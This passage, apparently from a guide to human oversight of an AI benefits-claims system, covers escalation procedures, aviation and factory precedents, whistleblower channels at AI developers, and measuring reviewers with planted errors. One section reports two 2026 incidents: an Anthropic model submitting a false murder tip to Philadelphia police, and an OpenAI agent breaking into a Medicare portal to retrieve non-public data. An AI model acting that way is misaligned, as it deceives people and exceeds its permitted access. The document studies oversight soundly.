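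A missed deadline for answering a concern needs a consequence. In the claims office, the hold stays in place and the concern passes automatically to the head of internal audit. Without that rule, a manager who disliked a concern could leave it unanswered.

The manager who bought the system decides first because she can change it the same afternoon, and sending every concern to an outsider would be slow. She has an interest in the answer, so her decision can be appealed. But a procedure doesn't help much if managers routinely reject the concerns raised through it, as happened at naviHealth, a US care-management company, where managers overruled staff who objected to an algorithm's predictions.

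### A misread medical certificate

Suppose a hospital changes its medical certificates to show the examination date instead of the expiry date. The AI reads the new date as the expiry date, so it treats the certificates as expired and drafts a smaller award.

At 10.20 on a Tuesday, Farrow corrects the third such draft in five working days. She logs a concern with the three files attached. Because she can't yet tell how widespread the fault is, she also stops every letter in her area. The analyst acknowledges the concern at 11.05 and searches the past four weeks of claims. Of 400 claims with medical evidence, ten included the new form, and the AI misread all ten. Reviewers had corrected eight of the drafts, one at a time, and approved the other two.

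By three o'clock the analyst has narrowed the hold to claims with the new form. Farrow's halt would have delayed 20 letters a day, while the narrower hold delays fewer than one. A hold can also hurt the applicants it protects, so the office pays them the smaller amount while they wait, because nobody disputes that they are owed at least that much.

On Wednesday afternoon the benefits manager decides to release the letters and put an on-screen warning beside every certificate from that hospital, writing that reviewers catch most of these errors. Farrow appeals on Thursday. She points out that two of the ten errors got past reviewers, and that a prompt to verify made no significant difference in Skitka's flying experiment. The head of internal audit agrees with Farrow on Friday. Staff will draft these letters by hand until the supplier fixes the fault, which takes about two hours of work a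 week.

The supplier's correction arrives nine working days later. Before lifting the hold, the analyst tests it on the ten misread certificates and on 50 others, in case the change has broken something that used to work. Farrow gets a written account of what changed, the two underpaid applicants get their arrears, and the reviewer register now lists this as a known error type.

The AI had been misreading the form for up to 20 working days before anyone raised a concern. The office then took three working days to settle it, so a faster decision would have saved little time. Automatically sending the analyst a weekly count of corrections by document type might have saved two weeks.

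### Speaking so that a superior hears

Farrow could put her objection in writing and attach the files, but airline crews have to object aloud, to someone senior, with only minutes to act. In December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other two cockpit crew members mentioned the falling fuel level but never insisted that he land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

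The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended assertiveness training for junior crew, and airlines built it into what they now call crew resource management. One technique is graded assertiveness, in which the junior person moves through agreed levels of directness and so doesn't have to decide on the spot how blunt to be. In a version called PACE, the levels are probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A first officer might ask whether the captain has seen the fuel reading, then say that the tanks will be empty in 15 minutes, then say that they must land now, and finally take control. Some airlines adopted a simpler rule, under which a pilot who gets no proper response to two challenges takes over. Captains learn the same levels, so they can recognise a challenge as a step in a procedure and are less likely to hear it as insolence.

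In a 1994 review of 37 major accidents involving crew error, the Safety Board found that in 31 of them crew members had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. The review covered only accidents, so it shows that these failures were common before crashes but not how often a challenge prevents one. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training. Trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators, but the studies could not establish whether it reduced accidents.

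An office can use these levels at no cost. For Farrow, they might be a question to a colleague, a logged concern, a hold and an appeal. If everyone knows that order, her colleagues have no reason to think she has lost her temper when she moves up a level.

### Stopping the line

At Toyota's car plants, any worker who sees a defect can pull a cord above the assembly line. This turns on a light and plays a tune, and a team leader comes over. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. Otherwise the line stops until they have dealt with the fault.

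At Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, each worker pulled a cord to call for help nearly a dozen times a shift, and typically only one of those pulls stopped the line, according to a 1992 Harvard Business School case study by Kazuhiro Mishina. Workers could pull the cord this often because most pulls brought help within a minute and caused nobody any trouble. If every pull had stopped the line and led to an interview with a manager, they would probably have saved it for emergencies.

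The best-known evidence that this way of working can succeed elsewhere comes from Fremont, California, where General Motors had closed a plant with a poor record. Toyota and General Motors reopened it together in 1984 with mostly the same workers, and within a few years its quality and productivity were among the best in the country. But Toyota introduced job security, new training and small teams along with the cord, so the plant's recovery can't show what the cord itself achieved.

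When the claims office named its reviewers, it gave them the authority to call a full halt. Toyota's experience suggests adding an easier way to signal a problem without one. If Farrow can set one letter aside and have the analyst look at it within the hour, she will ask for help more often and need the full halt less often.

### Confidential reports and just culture

Farrow took a risk by raising her concern, though the timeline doesn't show it. The search that followed found two wrong letters that reviewers, perhaps including Farrow herself, had approved. If the office punishes people for such discoveries, its reviewers will learn to correct drafts without reporting the errors.

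Aviation faced this problem in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. Under its Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot describes what happened, and NASA's analysts remove the names and send back a dated receipt. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspension. This protection applies only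 if the pilot reported within ten days, the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports and sends out alerts about hazards it finds in them. It warns that the reports can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report. For the same reason, nobody has isolated the reporting system's effect on accidents.

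Denmark offers a cleaner test of whether protecting people who report brings in more reports. In 2001 it made reporting by air traffic controllers compulsory, confidential and free of punishment. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, said reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Carelessness can't have increased 60-fold, so nearly all of the increase must be events that controllers would previously not have reported.

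These schemes don't excuse everything. Just culture is the principle that an organisation should treat honest error differently from recklessness. The safety engineer David Marx distinguishes three kinds of conduct, each with its own response:

- Human error is a slip or a miss. Farrow reads a certificate carefully and still overlooks the date. The office supports her and asks what made the date easy to miss.
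- At-risk behaviour is a short cut whose danger the person no longer sees. Farrow stops opening certificates from one hospital because they have always been fine. The office coaches her, and finds out whether her workload encouraged the short cut.
- Reckless behaviour means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Farrow approves 30 letters without opening any file, although she knows what that could do to the applicants. The office disciplines her.

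Whether a reviewer made an error or acted recklessly depends on how they did the review, whatever the outcome. Approving 30 letters unread is reckless even if every letter is correct, while a reviewer who checks carefully and misses a mistake has made an error, even if it leads to an eviction. The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, in which managers ask whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing in the same conditions. If they would, punishing the reviewer achieves little.

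Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents, objects that the line between error and recklessness doesn't exist until someone draws it, and that who draws it matters most. A manager who set the workload has an interest in calling a shortcut reckless. The claims office could let the head of internal audit make that judgement with a reviewer from another team.

### Dissent among experts

Sometimes two competent people read the same evidence and disagree, though neither has made a mistake. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has formal procedures for such disagreements. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can decline to concur with it, and the written objection goes to the manager who must sign the document. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of people who had no direct part in the original decision then examines the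 opinion. The panel usually includes someone from a list the employee proposed. A senior manager then decides in writing, and the employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff.

Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence and should shut until it did. The panel disagreed and the manager accepted its view. Peck lost his appeal in September 2014, and the plant kept running throughout.

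Whether that counts as a success depends on whether Peck was right about the licence. But the people who answered him had to address his argument, and outsiders could read both sides. The agency's records contain less about how dissent affects the employees who raise it. In an internal study in 2018, some employees who had used the agency's dissent procedures said this had hurt their careers.

A year-long process is useless for correcting a misread certificate. It suits setting a rule that covers many claims, such as the one proposed for self-employed people, because the office can wait a month for a better answer.

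### Post Office Horizon

The British Post Office had a way to report problems, and its postmasters used it for years. Horizon, the accounting system it began installing in its branches in 1999, sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew this before the installation began. Postmasters started complaining almost as soon as they had the system. The Post Office held them liable for the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them, each time maintaining that Horizon's data was wholly reliable.

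The inquiry estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence, more than the 736 that Kahn and colleagues cite. About 10,000 people are eligible for redress, and the families of 13 people who took their own lives attribute the deaths to Horizon.

A postmaster with an unexplained shortfall could ring a helpdesk. Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a branch in Oxfordshire, made 256 calls about transactions and balancing in the period before auditors arrived in 2008. She has always maintained that she got no meaningful help. She later went to prison, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Martin Griffiths, a postmaster in Ellesmere Port, sought help for about four years. According to his family, he came away feeling he was the only person with balancing problems. Many other postmasters who rang the helpdesk have made the same complaint. The inquiry retells such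 cases to show their human impact and makes no findings about exactly what happened in each.

If the helpdesk treats every call as one branch's problem, the obvious explanation is a careless or dishonest postmaster. Hundreds of similar calls, seen together, make a system fault far more likely. Postmasters had to gather that evidence themselves. They formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance in 2009, and about 555 claimants took the Post Office to court. In 2019, about 20 years after the system was first installed, a judge accepted their main arguments.

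From 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A postmaster could see only one branch's accounts, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might have shown a fault.

The failure to pool complaints was only part of the problem. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry is satisfied that several Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could produce false data. Yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Those people would have learned little from pooled complaints. The Post Office also needed someone with a duty to decide, by a deadline, whether the system was at fault, and it needed to stop recovering money in the meantime. Nigel Railton, who chairs the Post Office (2025), said after the report that the organisation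 "did not listen to postmasters". The inquiry has left the question of who knew what, and when, to later volumes. In November 2026 it was still giving the people it criticises a chance to respond.

In the claims office, therefore, nobody may use the AI's output as evidence in a dispute about whether the AI is right, so the analyst goes back to the certificate.

### Internal channels at AI developers

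Employees of AI companies may see a danger long before any regulator does, but raising it can be expensive. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a more recent dispute, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is enough to discourage everyone still working there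 from raising concerns. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that further dismissals at OpenAI showed the danger of relying on self-policing.

SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, makes part of an escalation procedure a legal requirement. It applies to companies that train the most powerful models, with the strictest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's transparency rules. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on what it has found and done. Each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

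LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers the quarterly reports to the board the most important feature, because they let directors oversee the channel as well as the risks. The monthly update also helps the employee judge whether to go to the authorities.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This eases the problem of proof that Sayidali and colleagues describe, but only for reports the law covers. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Worries about a chatbot's effect on children would probably not meet that definition. LawAI also notes that the law doesn't cover contractors, who often do safety testing, and that the state's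 fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation, so someone who reports a sincere hunch could be unprotected if their name came out.

Of the nine steps, SB 53 provides a recipient and a reply, and its monthly updates act as a kind of time limit. It doesn't require the company to pause anything, reach a decision by a given date or hear an appeal, so a company could comply by reporting every month for a year that the concern is still under investigation.

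Developers have also published their own procedures. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, the anonymous channel runs on software from NAVEX, an outside company, and outside research partners seem able to use it too. AIWI stresses that the published policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public. Under the 2024 version of the scaling policy, reports went to the officer in charge of it, and Anthropic promised a route to the board for reports about that officer. None of these documents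 gives the number of reports or their outcomes. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports that reach the state, which may provide some of the first such figures.

### Two late disclosures in 2026

Employees can use a channel for raising concerns only once they notice a problem. In two incidents in 2026, developers discovered what their AI agents had done on other people's websites weeks after it happened.

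On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the police complained that nobody had told them for months.

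The Australian case was more serious. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which had been researching medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

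| | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer discovers it | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | More than two months later |
| Developer tells the agency | 10 September, at least 29 days after discovery | 7 October, 81 days after the event |
| Agency reads the message | 11 September, almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it | 7 October |
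| News reaches the head of government's office | Nine days after the email | Not applicable |

The discovery date for Philadelphia comes from a TechCrunch report relayed by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. If that date is right, Anthropic told the police within about 19 days of finding out, and most of the 81 days passed before anyone at the company knew. Its main failure would then have been slow detection, which a reporting deadline would have helped with only if it also pushed the company to search its logs sooner.

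OpenAI was slow both to find the breach and to report it. It found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which partly explains the first 54 days of the delay, but it then knew for at least 29 more days before telling Australia. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to California. The Medicare breach probably doesn't meet that law's definition, which mostly requires injury, damage or deception of the developer. Under a similar time limit, though, Australia would have been told by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it was. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay.

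Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public at 2.42 am. Staff found the email in a routine sweep the next afternoon and took another four days to confirm the fault. A named contact would have helped, as would a rule that the sender phones if nobody acknowledges a serious notice within a few hours. The claims office and its AI supplier should exchange named contacts before a problem arises.

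### Measuring the procedure

Both timelines show why one figure for "time to resolve" is not enough. An office that records the date of each step can see which one is slow:

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first error to first concern | Weeks, when reviewers were correcting the error all along | Known only after someone has searched past cases |
| Time to acknowledgement | Any concern that has waited more than a day | An automatic reply acknowledges everything and reads nothing |
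| Time to decision, with the age of open concerns | Old concerns that nobody has decided | An average of closed concerns leaves out the worst ones |
| Share of concerns leading to a change | Close to zero, or close to 100% | A manager can count a reminder email as a change |
| Share of appeals that succeed | No appeals at all, or most of them succeeding | Small numbers swing widely from one quarter to the next |
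| Same fault raised again after closure | More than an occasional case | Reviewers may have given up raising it |
| Share of people who would raise a concern again | Lower among those whose concern failed | People may not answer candally if their manager runs the survey |

Suppose reviewers raise 24 concerns in a quarter. The office settles 20 in a median of two days, and four are still open after 60 days. A report covering only closed concerns would make the service look excellent, but it would omit the four open ones, which are probably the hardest and may include the most important.

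The share of concerns leading to a change has no ideal value. At a threshold of three errors in five days, some concerns will be about errors that clustered by chance, and these need only an explanation. If every concern leads to a change, reviewers are probably raising only problems they can already prove. If almost none do, either the threshold is too low or the manager isn't listening, and the written reasons should show which.

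The head of internal audit can also test the route by filing an invented concern once a quarter, timing the acknowledgement and then telling everyone it was a test. This takes a few minutes and would reveal an unread inbox before a real concern arrived.

A quarter without any concerns deserves a closer look, even if managers welcome it. On the figures used to set the threshold, coincidence alone should trigger a concern from Farrow's area in about one week in five. So even if the AI has no systematic fault, the chance of 13 weeks passing without a concern is about 6%. Unless the AI has become much more accurate, a quarter without concerns suggests that Farrow has stopped finding errors or stopped reporting them.

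## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

If Farrow raises no concerns for three months, the claims office needs to know whether the AI has improved or she has stopped noticing its mistakes. The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers reject or change, can't show which has happened. Most offices would still look at it first because their software already records it.

### Why the override rate misleads

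Suppose an AI gets 95% of its letters right. A perfect reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time, and a reviewer who approves everything unread agrees 100% of the time, so only five percentage points separate the best reviewer from a rubber stamp. Someone who rejects one letter in 20 at random has the same agreement rate as the perfect reviewer. For 1,000 letters, 50 of them wrong, the figures look like this:

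| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct letters rejected | Override rate | Errors sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Careful | 40 | 10 | 5% | 10 |
| Rejects one in 20 at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 5% | 47 or 48 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |

A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the careful reviewer's rate falls from 5% to 3%. The AI may have improved, so that only 25 letters in 1,000 are wrong and the reviewer catches 20 of them while still rejecting ten correct ones. Or the AI may be no better, and the reviewer may now catch only 20 of 50 errors while still rejecting ten correct letters. Both cases give 30 overrides, but five wrong letters go out in the first and 30 in the second.

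A rise is no more reassuring, because people's willingness to intervene depends on more than the error itself. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which answers were right. The list implied a fair mark of 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and a 2 for the others, making it too generous. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had, then asked all of them to give their own mark.

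When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, even with the answers already checked for them. Those who believed an AI had given it ended up about 0.3 points (22%) further away. When the mark was too generous, it made no significant difference whether teachers believed it came from a colleague or an AI.

Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so it can't show how often teachers would wrongly change a correct one. It does show that people may correct the same error to different degrees depending on who they think made it. An override rate reflects both this attitude and how well people check. The rate would also count a change from 5 to 6 as an override, although the student deserved an 8. In a claims office, the worry is that reviewers may let an AI's harsh mistakes stand, so the office should measure how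 often they catch wrongful refusals separately from how often they catch overgenerous awards.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and sensitivity

Judging a reviewer takes both the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs they reject) and the false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs they reject). The catch rate alone isn't enough, since a reviewer can reach 100% by rejecting everything. Psychologists combine the two figures into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"), which describes how well someone tells wrong outputs from correct ones:

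d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A reviewer who rejects wrong and correct letters equally often has a d′ of zero. A companion measure, the criterion, describes how much evidence a person wants before rejecting anything:

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

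A positive criterion means the person is reluctant to reject. The hypothetical reviewers below each check 100 letters, 11 of them wrong, about the error rate among the claims office's riskiest decisions. The last column subtracts the errors each reviewer introduces from the errors they correct.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
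| Reluctant to reject | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 | 0.99 | 5.4 |
| Moderate | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.40 | 4.4 |
| Suspicious | 92% | 14% | 2.5 | −0.16 | −2.3 |
| Worse at telling them apart | 80% | 14% | 1.9 | 0.12 | −3.7 |

The reluctant, moderate and suspicious reviewers are equally good at telling wrong letters from correct ones. A manager who tells the reluctant reviewer to be more critical may turn them into the suspicious one, who finds 50% more errors but does more harm than good if missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct letter. If missing an error were ten times as bad, the suspicious reviewer would be the best of the four.

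The formula cannot be used when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common correction is to adjust the count by half a case, so a reviewer who catches 20 errors out of 20 is counted as catching 19.5, or 97.5%.

False alarms are quick to measure because Osei rejects only about three letters a day, and a colleague can recheck those in half an hour. The catch rate is much harder to measure because the errors she missed are among the letters she approved. If she catches 80%, about 2.5% of her approved letters are wrong, so rechecking 100 of them would take nearly 17 hours and find two or three errors. It is much quicker to give her letters containing errors that the office already knows about.

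### How airports plant threats

A planted error is a known mistake added to the work under review to see whether the reviewer finds it. Airports have the most experience with this method, because real bombs are too rare to show how well screeners detect them. Many use threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software typically does this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025).

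The software picks an item and places it at a random position in the bag. If the screener suspects a threat, they press a button and learn at once whether the image was a test. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe three messages, for when the screener finds a projected threat, misses one after a set time, or raises an alarm on a bag with no projected threat. In the last case, staff search the bag. When the screener finds a projected threat, the software removes it and the screener examines the same bag again, since it may also contain a real weapon.

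At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose score falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before screening again. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) explains that in the United States, a monthly score below target can also lead to retraining. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs most US checkpoints, keeps the target secret.

### Why people miss rare errors

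Projected threats also make threats more common, which matters because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching artificial baggage images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

When targets are rare, people still seem able to see them but become far more reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Criterion, which measures reluctance to report a target, rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while d′, which measures the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so the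 true figure may be lower.

Some of these misses come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) summarises experiments in which people could correct an answer they had just given. This removed the effect in easy searches, presumably because people had pressed "nothing here" automatically, but it didn't help in difficult ones. An undo button might therefore let reviewers correct careless clicks without helping them find subtle mistakes in long files.

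Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing them to answer more slowly. The most effective was to interrupt the work with short bursts in which half the images contained a target and people learned whether they had found it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that false alarms also rose. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later study of professional screeners, in which detection improved during a set of bags with many threats and stayed better when threats became rare again. According to Chen and Howe, though, the benefit of such a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

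Chen and Howe therefore tried spreading planted targets throughout the task, as an alternative to the double reading of mammograms. One person read each image instead of two, which left room for the extra images without adding to anyone's workload. The planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their d′ was not convincingly better than with two readers. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

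Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had better results with the same idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They scattered 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a target. People found more of the ordinary targets and raised almost no false alarms. But when the researchers used two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind was planted, and people improved little at finding a kind they rarely saw. Wolfe's group had similarly found that frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun.

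Planting familiar errors may do little to help reviewers find new kinds, which are the hardest to find. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of rounds of a baggage-screening smartphone game and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest types of item.

All these experiments used images, and people reading a claims file may behave differently. The rarity of errors should also matter less for the office's riskiest letters, where one in nine is wrong, than for its random sample of the others, where fewer than 3% are. Planting one error among Osei's 30 daily letters raises the share that are wrong only from about 11% to 14%. The main reason to plant errors is to measure her catch rate, and any gain in alertness is secondary.

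### What the scores are worth

A test is useful only if people cannot recognise it as a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected threats from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, an implausible place to hide one. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those inside a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

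Even so, screeners' scores are related to how well they detect real items. Buser and colleagues compared scores from 1.2 million projected threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. However, screeners found a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone will find 90% of real weapons. The scores are better for comparing screeners, or for following them over time, than for estimating how many threats get through.

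Comparing individuals takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required between 93 and 189 projected threats per screener, depending on the half-year. A reliability of 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for someone, required 159 to 324. Reaching 0.9 required 357 to 728, but the average screener saw only 345 in six months.

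As airport screeners' average catch rate rose to 90% and beyond, their scores clustered near the top, which made it harder to tell the screeners apart. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the test images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images as the average approaches 90%.

### Planted errors in the claims office

If the claims office plants an average of one error per reviewer per day, each reviewer meets about 20 a month. The table gives three results that all come to 80%, with the range of true catch rates that fits each result reasonably well (the 95% interval):

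| Data | Errors caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for a month | 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| Three reviewers for a month | 48 of 60 | 68% to 88% |
| One reviewer for ten months | 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% |

A month's data can't rank the reviewers. If all three had a true catch rate of 80%, the best and worst would still differ by about three errors out of 20 in a typical month, or 15 percentage points. The airport figures point the same way. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of tests:

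new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the known reliability and k is the new number of tests divided by the old one. Twenty tests give a reliability of 0.33 if it takes 93 to reach 0.7, and only 0.20 if it takes 189. If the office's reviewers differ from one another about as much as the screeners did, at least two-thirds of the variation between their monthly scores would be luck, which is far too much for a score that affects anyone's pay or job.

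The office can use the monthly figure for the whole team. A fall from 48 errors caught out of 60 to 36 would rarely happen by chance and should be investigated. A fall to 42 could easily be chance, and confirming it would take between two and three months of data from both before and after the fall. The team figure can also hide a weak reviewer. If two people catch 18 errors each and the third catches 12, the team's total is still 48. After ten months at those rates, the weaker reviewer would have caught 120 of 200, with an interval of about 53% to 67%, and the office could be confident that the difference was real. By then, the AI, the test cases and the reviewer may all have changed.

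Because of the tests, each reviewer checks one fewer real letter a day, so the team misses about five real errors a month that it would otherwise have caught. Auditing approved letters takes longer but also finds real errors. Suppose Osei correctly rejects 54 letters in a month and approves 540, and a colleague rechecks 100 of the approved ones and finds three wrong. That suggests she missed about 16 altogether, a catch rate of 77%. The interval runs from about 54% to 91%, which is roughly as precise as an estimate from 20 planted errors. The rechecking takes nearly 17 hours, while the planted errors take Osei little more than three, plus the time to prepare them.

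The office still needs an occasional audit, just as airports still need covert tests. If Osei catches 90% of planted errors but an audit suggests she catches only half of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy to spot.

### Planting errors without sending them out

The safest planted error is a complete test case. The analyst copies a closed claim, changes the name, address and dates, and attaches a draft containing a mistake the AI once made. No applicant is waiting for the letter, so approving it harms nobody. Some airport systems do the same with pre-recorded images of whole bags. Staff can discard unrealistic images in advance. They can also include harmless bags to measure false alarms, which Buser and colleagues couldn't do with their data.

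The office could instead alter the draft on a live claim, in the way that airports add a gun to a real passenger's bag. The test is then harder to recognise, but a mistake could reach an applicant. Either way, the office needs a few safeguards:

- The software stops every planted letter from going out, whatever the reviewer decides.
- As soon as the reviewer decides, the screen reveals the test and points out the mistake.
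- If the claim is live, the original draft goes back into the queue for a full check, because it may contain a real error.
- At the end of the day, someone other than the analyst confirms that every planted letter has come out again. If one is missing, no letters go out until they find it.
- The analyst keeps planted errors out of the count of real corrections. Otherwise, three similar tests in a week could trigger a formal concern about a fault that doesn't exist.

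Reviewers should get credit only if they name the planted mistake. A reviewer who rejects a letter because she dislikes its wording has not caught the error.

The office should tell reviewers immediately when they pass or fail a test, but should not confirm every correct approval. Caruso and colleagues found that the rarity of targets had a stronger effect in studies that told people after every image whether they were right, probably because people come to expect nothing after a long run of "correct, nothing there". In experiments by Becker and colleagues, giving feedback only after planted targets improved detection.

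Reviewers also learn from feedback when a test is over. If Osei knows that there is exactly one planted error a day, she can relax once she has found it. Giving each letter a one-in-30 chance of being a test avoids this. About a third of days will then have no planted error and about a quarter will have two or more.

### Secrecy, consent and gaming

Reviewers should know that the office plants errors, why it does so and who sees the results, but not which letters are tests. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because they thought no clinic could deceive professional radiologists about them, and the screeners Buser and colleagues studied knew about theirs. The office loses little by being open, while a reviewer who discovers a secret test has good reason to distrust the next instruction from management. Before the first test, the office should agree the rules with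 its reviewers, including how long it keeps individual results.

Reviewers can score higher on the tests without checking any better. They may warn each other about a suspicious claim, or notice that test applicants have no payment history. The analyst can ask after each test whether the reviewer recognised it as a test, and can give someone from another team 20 letters to see if they can spot the planted one. Rejecting more letters also raises the catch rate, so the office should always report the catch rate and the false alarm rate together.

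A manager who wants to show that oversight works can game the tests too, by having the analyst plant obvious mistakes. The head of internal audit should therefore approve the test cases, and the benefits manager should have no part in choosing them. The cases should include missing information as well as wrong statements, and mistakes that favour the applicant as well as mistakes that hurt them. They should also include a few faults that are not in the reviewer register, because otherwise the tests would measure how well reviewers remember the register.

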